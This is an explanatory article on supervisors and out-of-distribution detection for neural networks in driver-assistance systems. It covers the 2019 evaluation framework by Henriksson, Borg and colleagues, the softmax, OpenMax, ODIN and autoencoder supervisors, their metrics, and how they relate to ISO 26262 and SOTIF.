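# Markus Borg and Jens Henriksson on supervisors and out-of-distribution detection for neural networks in cars

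## What a supervisor is and why a car's neural network may need one

A supervisor is a monitor that runs beside a neural network and accepts or rejects each of the network's inputs or predictions. Driver assistance and self-driving functions use deep neural networks to find vehicles, lanes and pedestrians in camera images. These networks learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and they can fail on images unlike their training data, often without any outward sign. Engineers may therefore want a supervisor in a car. Between 2019 and 2023, Jens Henriksson, Markus Borg and colleagues in Swedish industry and academia developed a common way to compare supervisors, measured how well several perform, and built one into a simulated emergency braking system.

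If engineers train a network only on images of a sunny highway and the car then drives into fog, contrast drops, the outlines of other vehicles blur, and the camera images no longer look like anything in the training set. The network still produces an output for every image, which may be "car, 95%" or "empty road, 95%". These percentages are illustrative. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) tested a supervisor on simulated images of sunny and foggy highways, but with no classifier attached.

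### Why a high probability need not mean a familiar image

The percentage comes from the network's last step. A classifier, meaning a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, first computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people commonly read these as probabilities. With n classes and scores v₁ to vₙ, the probability of class j is

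P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

Suppose the classes are car, truck and pedestrian, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the score for car from 2 to 4 increases its probability to 94%, because the exponential function grows quickly. Only the differences between the scores affect the result, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 67%, 24% and 9%. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same percentages as one that matches a class well. The percentages for the listed classes always add up to 100%, which leaves none for "something else".

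In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network gave its top class an average probability of 91%. But in a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about nine times in ten. The top softmax probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as still hard to beat.

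### Score, threshold and safe track

Henriksson and colleagues require only that a supervisor give each input a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. An engineer sets a threshold, and the supervisor accepts inputs that score below it and rejects those that score above it. When the supervisor accepts an input, the rest of the car's software may use the network's output.

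For the softmax baseline, the anomaly score is one minus the highest class probability. The 94% car from the example scores 0.06 and the 67% car scores 0.33, so a threshold of 0.2 accepts the first and rejects the second. That threshold would also accept a noise image with the average top probability of 91%, which scores 0.09. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would reject the noise image, but it would also reject the 94% car.

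Another supervisor, the variational autoencoder, is a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It uses only the camera image and gives a high score to images that fit its model of the training data badly. OpenMax compares the classifier's raw outputs with the typical pattern of outputs for each class. It is one of two supervisors that Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tested in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*.

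A rejection helps only if something else can take over. In the authors' 2019 vision, a rejection redirects the software to a "safe track", a fallback built without machine learning, which engineers can develop and certify by conventional methods. The idea came from workshops with Swedish vehicle engineers, described in *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018). Cristofer Englund, a co-author of both papers, had earlier helped build a similar fallback into the ink control system of a newspaper printing press, which switched from a neural network to a traditional controller when the network's predictions went wrong.

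An architecture that restricts a component in this way is called a safety cage, though Henriksson uses "supervisor" and "safety cage" for much the same thing in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023). In his online summary of the thesis, he stresses that a supervisor acts on incoming data, whereas monitoring in ordinary safety design may only observe.

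A fallback is much harder to find for a camera than for a printing press. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks, so a safe track is unlikely to contain a conventional pedestrian detector that works as well as the network. More plausibly, the safe track would slow the car, stop it or return control to the driver. Those actions carry their own risks. The workshop participants worried about needless emergency braking and the rear-end collisions it could cause. Henriksson and colleagues also ask whether a supervisor improves safety if it is itself a neural network, as a variational autoencoder is. Their partial answer is that safety engineers have long relied on redundancy between independently built components.

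### How out-of-distribution detection differs from related tasks

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the network's training data. Detecting such inputs is different from detecting the network's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes. Their network misclassified an unaltered test picture of a frog. It correctly recognised a cat in a picture brightened by a factor of four, though brightening images that much cut its accuracy from 94% to 38%. An ideal OOD detector would accept the misclassified frog picture and reject the correctly classified cat picture.

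Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. They add that nobody can say exactly where out-of-distribution (OOD) input begins, since the network was still right 80% of the time at a brightness factor of two. Fog poses the same problem, because the network may well recognise a car in light fog. Henriksson concedes in the thesis that an OOD detector takes no account of whether the network would have handled the input correctly. He partly answers this objection by saying that worse performance with known limits is better than excellent performance with unexpected failures. On that view, it is worth rejecting even a correct reading in fog until someone has measured how often such readings are correct.

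A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A classifier for cats and dogs may give 50% to each on a blurred photograph of a small dog, even though its training data contained many such photographs. It may also label an airplane "dog" with high probability if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the airplane example to argue that small changes won't fix methods based on a classifier's uncertainty, because training never required the classifier to learn what distinguishes airplanes from cats and dogs.

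Borg and colleagues had already cited a related warning from the machine learning researcher Kush Varshney. A classifier that can decline to answer should do so near the boundary between two classes, and also wherever it had too few training examples, even if the input is far from a boundary. The softmax baseline responds to sparse data only by chance.

A driving function's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic that engineers designed it for. Dario and colleagues point out that the ODD need not match the training data. If a highway pilot's ODD includes fog but its makers trained it only on sunny images, a foggy image is OOD even though the car is still inside its ODD. If the car instead exceeds the function's maximum speed on a sunny highway, it has left its ODD even though every camera image resembles the training data. A supervisor that receives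 only images cannot detect this, but a simple speed check can.

Researchers in this area don't use terms consistently. Henriksson's thesis uses "anomaly" for what a scratched lens produces, "open set recognition" for dealing with new kinds of object, and "outlier detection" for the whole field. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" when the network gets it wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for inputs whose internal representation in the network lacks the features its final stage relies on.

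### ISO 26262 and SOTIF

Car makers develop safety-related electronics under ISO 26262, a 2011 standard that covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It grades these hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. A network can misread a pedestrian in fog without malfunctioning in this sense, because every component may be working as built. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard assumes a full specification, but nobody can write one for what a pedestrian looks like, and the training set used instead is bound to be incomplete. They found that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning. Source code review requires code that a person can read, but a large network may consist of hundreds of millions of numerical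 weights. Coverage testing checks that the tests have run every part of a program, but a single image can run most of the code behind a network without showing that the network will handle the next image correctly. The workshops that Borg and colleagues ran left open what sufficient coverage would mean.

SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", deals with the hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. It appeared as a provisional specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019 and became a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe, and engineers try to shrink the two unsafe groups. Fog starts out as unknown and unsafe if nobody on the project has considered it. If a simulation or test drive then shows the network misreading a pedestrian in fog, the scenario becomes known and unsafe. The engineers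 can improve the network or restrict the function so that it does not rely on the network in fog. If that works, the scenario becomes known and safe.

A supervisor is a restriction of this kind. In their second 2019 paper, Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for one, and they describe themselves as the first to place supervisors for perception within SOTIF. Because an anomaly score depends on distance from the training data and not on a list of dangers, a supervisor might also reject unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably, but Henriksson observes that the SOTIF standard does not elaborate on how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

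### The researchers and their papers

Henriksson did this work as an industrial doctoral student at the engineering company Semcon and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Borg, a software engineering researcher, was then at RISE, Sweden's state research institute, and later worked at the software company CodeScene and at Lund University. Henriksson's thesis for the licentiate, an intermediate Swedish degree, was *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (2020). He defended his doctorate on 20 October 2023, as the vehicle safety research centre SAFER reported in *Jens Henriksson earns a PhD in Deep Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2023).

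Borg and Henriksson collaborated in SMILE, a series of projects on verifying machine learning in vehicles. The first brought together RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo, Semcon and the electronics firm QRTech. In 2017 it surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify such systems. The respondents had volunteered through the project's network and LinkedIn, so the figure is a rough indication at best. The second, SMILE II, supported both 2019 papers on supervisors.

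The main papers came in this order:

- **May 2018:** Henriksson, Borg and Englund interviewed two experts about adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning.
- **December 2018:** Borg and colleagues reviewed research on verifying such systems and reported the SMILE workshops and survey.
- **April 2019:** Henriksson and colleagues proposed a framework of datasets and seven metrics for comparing supervisors.
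- **September 2019:** Henriksson and colleagues tracked two supervisors while the networks they watched were still in training.
- **February 2021:** A journal version extended those experiments to three supervisors and four networks.
- **September 2021:** Henriksson, Christian Berger and Stig Ursing studied how a detector copes with partly hidden pedestrians.
- **March 2023:** Borg, as first author, published the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, with a supervisor that Henriksson designed.
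- **July 2023:** Henriksson, Berger, Ursing and Borg applied the idea to single pixels in images of real streets.

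## The 2019 framework for comparing supervisors

In the 2010s, researchers who proposed a new supervisor usually chose their own test scenario and metric. In their April 2019 paper, *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson and colleagues objected that this left nobody able to tell which supervisor was best, or even whether any gave promising results. A supervisor that separates photographs from random noise almost perfectly may do worse than another on foggy roads. Henriksson and colleagues proposed that everyone use the same datasets, plots and metrics, and hold the supervised network fixed.

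### Six test cases and a fixed network

In each test case, a network learns from the training images of an inlier set. The supervisor then scores that set's test images mixed with outliers from elsewhere. Four combinations of datasets give six cases because the simulated and the real driving images each have two kinds of outlier.

| Inliers | Outliers | Training images | Inlier test images | Outlier images |
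|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Omniglot, characters from over 50 alphabets | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pro-SiVIC, simulated sunny highway | The same highway in fog | 7,629 | 788 | 787 |
| Pro-SiVIC, simulated sunny highway | Simulated city streets | 7,629 | 788 | 488 |
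| DR(eye)VE, real driving in dry daylight | Night driving | 120,000 | 127,500 | 75,000 |
| DR(eye)VE, real driving in dry daylight | Rain | 120,000 | 127,500 | 60,000 |

The handwriting case is deliberately simple. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are harder to tell apart because some animals and vehicles appear in both. The highway images come from a commercial driving simulator, and the researchers chose highways because a highway pilot might be one of the first fully self-driving products. DR(eye)VE contains 74 five-minute driving videos labeled for weather and daylight. Its frame counts overstate its variety. A five-minute video at 25 frames a second holds 7,500 frames, so the 60,000 rainy frames amount to eight drives.

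Within a test case, every supervisor must monitor the same trained network. A supervisor may use signals from inside the network if the other supervisors have access to them too, but it must not learn from the outliers in the test. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, later explained how comparing detection methods on different classifiers can mislead. Some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that makes it worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot and so get a better detection score.

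### Four plots and a worked example

The framework starts with four plots. One shows how the anomaly scores of inliers and outliers are spread, as two histograms on the same axis. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of outliers that the supervisor rejects, against the false positive rate, the share of inliers that it rejects. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of rejected samples that really are outliers, against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. The risk-coverage curve brings in the network's own mistakes:

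coverage = accepted samples / all samples

risk = (accepted inliers that the network misclassifies + accepted outliers) / accepted samples

Suppose a test has 100 inliers, of which the network classifies 90 correctly, and 100 outliers. As the threshold tightens, the supervisor might behave like this:

| Threshold | Inliers accepted (correct) | Outliers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
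| None | 100 (90) | 100 | 100% | 110/200 = 55% |
| Very lax | 95 (87) | 40 | 67.5% | 48/135 = 36% |
| Lax | 80 (76) | 10 | 45% | 14/90 = 16% |
| Strict | 70 (68) | 5 | 37.5% | 7/75 = 9% |
| Very strict | 40 (40) | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Extreme | 5 (5) | 0 | 2.5% | 0% |

At the lax threshold, the 14 errors are 4 misclassified inliers and 10 outliers. The seven metrics condense the plots into single numbers:

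| Metric | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier | about 0.91 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | about 0.9 |
| TPR05 | Share of outliers rejected when the supervisor rejects 5% of inliers | 0.60 |
| P95 | Precision when the supervisor rejects 95% of outliers | 95/125 = 0.76 |
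| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted when the supervisor rejects 95% of inliers | 0 |
| CBPL | Coverage at which risk returns to the network's original error rate | about 0.38 |
| CBFAD | Coverage at which the supervisor catches every outlier ("coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection") | 40/200 = 0.20 |

The network's original error rate is 10%. Risk is above 10% at the lax threshold and below it at the strict one, so CBPL lies between 37.5% and 45%. If risk falls evenly between the two thresholds, CBPL is about 38%.

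The framework includes AUPRC because outliers may be rare in practice. With 10 outliers in the example instead of 100, the lax threshold would still reject 90% of them and 20% of the inliers, so its point on the ROC curve would stay the same. But only 9 of its 29 rejections would be outliers, so precision would drop from 82% to 31%.

### The softmax supervisor on small photographs

Henriksson and colleagues demonstrated the framework on three of the six cases. For CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, they used the softmax baseline to monitor VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier with 91.9% accuracy.

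The supervisor's AUROC was 0.857, but its other results were less impressive. TPR05 was 0.284, so if the supervisor may reject only 5% of the normal images, it misses 72% of the outliers. P95 was 0.623, which means that catching 95% of the outliers also requires rejecting about 57% of the normal images. CBPL was 0.2264, so the supervisor can accept only 4,528 of the 20,000 test images if it is to restore the network's original accuracy. At that accuracy, about 4,160 of the accepted predictions are correct. The network alone classified about 9,190 of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the supervisor restores the accuracy by rejecting more than half of the correct predictions.

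CBFAD was 0, since no threshold excluded every outlier and still accepted any inputs. The risk-coverage curve stayed above zero even as coverage fell to zero, so some of the most confident predictions were wrong. The researchers concluded that the top softmax probability does not reflect how likely a prediction is to be correct. That is probably right, though the shared classes make the evidence less clear, because the framework counted a prediction as an error even when the network correctly recognised an animal in a Tiny ImageNet picture.

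### The autoencoder on simulated roads

The other demonstration used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image x into a range of plausible values for a short code z, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that range. Training rewards faithful rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, p(z). The trained pair gives a lower bound on the log-probability of an image under the model:

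log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), lies from the bell curve. The anomaly score is the negative of the bound, so an image that the model rebuilds badly or encodes in an unusual way gets a high score.

Henriksson and colleagues trained the autoencoder on sunny highway images, then tested it on sunny highway test images with fog added and on images of city streets. AUROC was 1 in both cases, but the histograms of anomaly scores showed that the foggy images scored far above the sunny highway images, while the city images scored much closer to them.

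That gap matters when an engineer has to choose one threshold. Suppose sunny images score up to 10, city streets start at 12 and fog starts at 30. A threshold of 20 separates fog from sunny images perfectly but misses every city image that scores below 20. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that an AUROC of 1 guarantees only that some perfect threshold exists for each pair of datasets. They tested ODIN, a supervisor that slightly perturbs each image before it reads the softmax output, on a CIFAR-10 network. With a single threshold that rejected 5% of normal images, ODIN missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images but 51% of a set of house numbers, although its AUROC for the house numbers was 0.90.

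Their remedy is to plot the false positive and false negative rates against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. A lower result means a wider gap between inliers and outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had a better AUROC than another detector (0.991 against 0.974) but a worse average area (0.336 against 0.264). One weakness of the new metric is that squaring every score would change it without changing the ranking. The histograms that the Swedish researchers asked for in 2019 show the gap directly, but squaring would change them too, and readers have to compare them by eye.

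### What the numbers depend on, and what changed later

The histograms show that fog was the easier case, even though CBFAD was better for city streets (0.62) than for fog (0.5). Both figures are the share of inliers in the test. A perfect supervisor, which accepts every inlier and no outlier, would score 787/1,574 = 0.5 for fog and 788/1,276 = 0.62 for city streets. (The paper gives the number of sunny test images as both 787 and 788.) With ten times as many city images, the same supervisor would have scored 0.14. CBPL also depends on the mix of inliers and outliers, so coverage in such a test is a poor guide to how often a supervisor would accept images on real roads.

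FNR95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 95% of normal input, so a braking system supervised at that threshold would almost never be available. The softmax supervisor's FNR95 of 0.0022 means that 22 of the 10,000 outliers got through, along with only 500 of the 10,000 normal images. Henriksson and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their second 2019 paper that a low FNR95 would probably matter more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical application.

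That second paper left out CBFAD because nobody can expect full separation of two datasets that share classes. Its results table seems to have the P95 and FNR95 columns swapped. It lists P95 values of about 0.01 or less, but with equal numbers of inliers and outliers, precision at 95% recall cannot fall below 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49.

The longer journal study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021), cuts the list to four metrics. It keeps AUROC and CBPL, and adds the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is the share of normal input lost when the supervisor catches 95% of the outliers. In the worked example, this rate is 30%. It suits a safety engineer better than FNR95 because it sets the safety level first and then measures the lost availability. P95 becomes redundant because it and this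 rate can be calculated from each other when the test sets are equal in size.

Such figures are comparable across papers only if the papers treat the same class as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some researchers treat inliers as positive and others outliers. If inliers are positive, the metric gives the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers.

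The fourth metric, coverage at a 10% error rate, sets the same error target for every network. CBPL, by contrast, penalises accurate networks, because a network with 95% accuracy has to get its risk back down to 5%, while one with 86% accuracy only has to reach 14%. Henriksson and colleagues found this penalty counterintuitive.

Both coverage metrics have an upper limit that can be used to check published results. Only inliers can yield correct predictions, so with N inliers, N outliers and an accuracy of a, the supervisor can accept at most aN correct predictions. CBPL is the coverage at which risk is back at 1 − a, where correct predictions make up a share a of everything accepted. The total accepted therefore cannot exceed N, and CBPL cannot exceed 50%. At a 10% error rate, the total cannot exceed aN/0.9, which limits coverage to 55.6% even for a network with perfect accuracy. Yet the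 journal study, with 10,000 images in each set, reports CBPL values of up to 52.9% and coverage at 10% error of up to 57.0%. The researchers attribute coverage above 50% to the rejection of inliers that the network would have misclassified. That cannot raise CBPL above 50%, since each rejected mistake allows only one more outlier to be accepted. Some of the figures must therefore have been calculated in a way that departs from the stated definitions, and differences of a few percentage points between them should be given little weight.

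### Unfamiliar input or wrong answers?

All of this assumes that a supervisor should catch unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues think it should catch wrong predictions instead, and they tested how much the difference matters. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every outlier and accepts every inlier, for two network designs and 27 outlier sets. When the outliers belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because it accepted every inlier that the network misclassified. It missed a larger share when the outliers were altered versions of familiar images.

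In the worked example, there are 110 errors without a supervisor, 100 from outliers and 10 from misclassified inliers. A perfect OOD detector stops only the outliers, so it catches 91% of the errors. If the test had only 10 outliers, it would catch half. The percentage again depends on the mix of inliers and outliers, but the detector misses the misclassified inliers in both cases. Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking changed depending on whether the target was errors or outliers. The monitor that caught the most errors did not stand out at catching outliers.

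Classifiers misclassify even some of the images they were trained on, which is partly why *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, treats wrong predictions as what a monitor should detect. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. When they left misclassified training images out of the data used to set up a monitor, it caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and its precision fell by a very small but statistically significant amount.

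Six of the seven metrics in the 2019 framework, including AUROC, FNR95 and CBFAD, treat a misclassified inlier as an input the supervisor should accept. The seventh, CBPL, is based on the risk-coverage curve, which counts a misclassified inlier as an error, so CBPL improves when the supervisor rejects it. Jaeger and colleagues want the area under this curve to be the main metric for the whole field. When they used it to compare methods from several research communities, the softmax baseline did best overall. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) uses the same area, but counts both accepted outliers and misclassified inliers as errors. It also compares the curve with the best one an ideal supervisor could achieve for the same network, which separates the quality of the supervisor from the accuracy of the classifier.

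The choice of metric can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, OOD detectors had an average AUROC close to chance. Yet for every detector, rejecting the highest-scoring samples reduced prediction error more than random rejection did in most settings.

The framework counts every accepted outlier as an error. This is correct for a new class, because no correct label is available to the network, but wrong for an image that is merely harder to read, such as one taken in fog. Suppose the outliers in the worked example are foggy images and the network classifies 80% of them correctly. The true error rate without a supervisor is then 30/200, or 15%, but the framework gives 55%. At the lax threshold, if the network classifies 8 of the 10 accepted foggy images correctly, the true risk is 7% instead of 16%. When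 the outliers have labels, evaluators can easily fix this by counting only the wrong predictions. The simulated highway demonstration had no classifier, so this check was not possible there.

Li and colleagues accept that finding unfamiliar input can be a sensible goal, but argue that existing detectors measure something else. They trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. One detector measured how far the classifier's internal features were from those of the training images. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because dogs and cats produced much the same features.

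Models that estimate the probability of an image, as the autoencoder does, avoid that problem but have another. An image can be improbable under the training data without being more probable under any other source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data exactly gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating higher values as more anomalous gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie. The autoencoder's perfect scores on simulated fog and city streets are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with snow, glare or a dirty lens.

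The two criticisms conflict because they concern different goals. A softmax score that rises when the classifier hesitates between cat and dog is useful for finding mistakes, but that behavior is a defect if the goal is to find unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues would keep both goals and use separate monitors. One would check the operational design domain, another would check for input unlike the training data, and a third would check for signs that the network itself is failing.

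Henriksson and Borg's later work moved towards defining in-distribution data by the network's errors. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a study of street images, reported the area under the ROC curve and a risk-coverage curve for single pixels. It treated a whole dataset as in-distribution if some threshold met preset limits on risk and coverage, whatever country or camera the images came from. Guérin and colleagues had described a similar definition, based on a network's accuracy over a set of images, as unambiguous, but noted that it cannot classify a single image.

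## How a network's training affects its supervisor

The April 2019 framework compares supervisors on one fixed network, so it cannot show whether a supervisor that works on one version of a network will work on the next. This matters to any car maker that retrains its networks. Henriksson, Borg and colleagues studied this question in their second 2019 paper and again in their 2021 journal study. They saved copies of several networks during training and ran the same supervisors on each copy.

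### How the three supervisors work

The softmax baseline, which scores an image as one minus its highest class probability, has nothing to tune apart from the threshold.

OpenMax also uses the scores of the other classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that the scores of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, but an image made to fool the network may raise the hammerhead score without the usual pattern in the other scores.

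To set up OpenMax, an engineer averages the raw scores of all correctly classified training images in a class to get the class's typical output. The engineer then measures each image's distance from that average and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.

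When a new image arrives, OpenMax gives each of the top few classes a weight w, which is near 1 if the output is typical of the class and near 0 if it is not. It multiplies the class's raw score v by the weight and moves the remainder to an extra "unknown" class:

new score of class j = wⱼvⱼ

score of "unknown" = (1 − w₁)v₁ + (1 − w₂)v₂ + …

The image that softmax labelled "car, 94%" had raw scores of 4 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for pedestrian. If the output is unusual for a car, OpenMax might give car a weight of 0.25. The car score then falls to 1, and the 3 points removed go to "unknown". Softmax over the four classes gives 76% for unknown and 10% for car, so OpenMax rejects the image. It also rejects images whose highest probability is too low. Bendale and Boult kept this check because a new kind of shark may produce an output close to that of a known shark.

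ODIN changes both the softmax calculation and the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide every raw score by a constant T, the temperature:

P(j) = exp(vⱼ/T) / (exp(v₁/T) + … + exp(vₙ/T))

At the usual T = 1, the highest probability depends mainly on the gap between the best class and the runner-up, while at T = 1,000 it depends on the gap between the best class and the average of all classes. Suppose image A has scores of 10, 6 and 0, and image B has 6, 1 and 0. At T = 1, softmax gives A a highest probability of 98.2% and B 99.1%, so A seems less familiar. At T = 1,000, the figures are 33.49% and 33.46%, so B seems less familiar.

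ODIN then shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the highest probability:

altered image = x + ε · sign(gradient of log P(top class) with respect to x)

The shift tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. Liang and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet, a network with many connections between its layers, trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, ODIN accepted 7.5% of Tiny ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR-10's image size, compared with 40.8% for the softmax baseline. However, they had chosen T and ε separately for each outlier set, using 1,000 of its images.

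### The second 2019 study

Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16 and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, three times each. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. The first run was plain. The second used augmentation, which randomly added noise to the images or rotated, shifted or cropped them. The third combined augmentation with a changing learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the weights. Every ten epochs, the researchers tested the softmax baseline and OpenMax on a mix of CIFAR-10 test images and Tiny ImageNet images.

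These are the results for the most accurate copy from each run. The last column depends on a correction explained below.

| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, OpenMax | Outliers missed per 10,000 at FNR95, baseline / OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 | 45 / 41 |
| VGG16, augmented | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 | 15 / 12 |
| VGG16, augmented, changing rate | 91.95% | 0.814 | 0.840 | 105 / 97 |
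| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 | 15 / 23 |
| DenseNet, augmented | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 | 24 / 35 |
| DenseNet, augmented, changing rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 | 49 / 55 |

Across all the saved copies, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Henriksson and colleagues concluded that techniques that help a network generalise to new images also help its supervisor. The many points in the plots come from only six training runs, and copies saved ten epochs apart are often nearly the same network. Each run also changed both the training method and the accuracy, so the study cannot show which one helped the supervisor.

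VGG16 with a changing learning rate is an exception. It was slightly more accurate than the augmented version, but the baseline supervisor's AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.814. The two supervisors' labels may be swapped for this run, because several of its other metrics follow the pattern that the opposite supervisor shows everywhere else. If so, the baseline's AUROC was 0.840, still slightly below the augmented version's.

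The P95 and FNR95 columns in the paper's table appear to be swapped, since the P95 values are too low to be precisions and the FNR95 values are impossible. Even the lowest FNR95, 0.55, would mean that a supervisor that rejects 95% of normal images still misses 55% of outliers. Its AUROC could then be at most 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.48, but every AUROC in the table is above 0.8. The table is from the copy that Henriksson and colleagues posted online in March 2021, and the conference version may differ.

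With the columns swapped back, the numbers fit the researchers' statement that the most accurate networks miss more outliers. For DenseNet with the baseline, misses rise from 15 to 24 and then 49 per 10,000. Henriksson and colleagues offer two reasons: overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images and becomes overconfident about new ones, and the fact that CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet share some classes. The second reason makes the result less worrying, since a better network may recognise more of the Tiny ImageNet dogs as dogs.

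The correction also weakens the paper's case for OpenMax, which the researchers called superior for most epochs. The corrected P95 values imply that the baseline rejects 37% to 41% of normal images, and OpenMax 60% to 62%, when each catches 95% of outliers in the plain and augmented runs. A safety engineer who needed to catch most outliers would choose the baseline, despite its lower AUROC.

The two papers' values for CBPL, the coverage left once the supervisor restores the network's original accuracy, are harder to reconcile, and neither paper explains the difference. The later paper reports 0.46 for a VGG16 with 91.95% accuracy and the softmax baseline as supervisor. In April, Henriksson and colleagues had reported 0.2264 for a VGG16 with 91.9% accuracy, using the same supervisor and datasets.

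The lower figure is more plausible because it agrees with the April paper's P95, while the second paper's figures conflict with each other. For the most accurate DenseNet with OpenMax, the CBPL of 0.42 means that the supervisor accepts about 8,400 of 20,000 images, of which about 460 are errors, so it must have caught at least 95% of the outliers while rejecting at most 21% of the normal images. But the corrected P95 for the same network and supervisor implies that it rejected 78% of the normal images.

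### The journal extension

For the 2021 study, Henriksson and colleagues added ODIN and two Wide ResNets, WRN-28 and WRN-40, whose layers are broader than usual. They trained all four networks for 200 epochs with the same settings and kept 21 copies of each. As outliers, they used 10,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet, the SVHN dataset of house-number photographs, and random noise. The table gives AUROC for the most accurate copy of each network, in the order ODIN / OpenMax / softmax baseline.

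| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.874 / 0.848 / 0.867 | 0.972 / 0.932 / 0.953 | 0.955 / 0.952 / 0.990 |
| VGG16 | 0.865 / 0.835 / 0.849 | 0.882 / 0.854 / 0.893 | 0.055 / 0.060 / 0.330 |
| WRN-28 | 0.891 / 0.875 / 0.876 | 0.835 / 0.844 / 0.888 | 0.998 / 0.956 / 0.977 |
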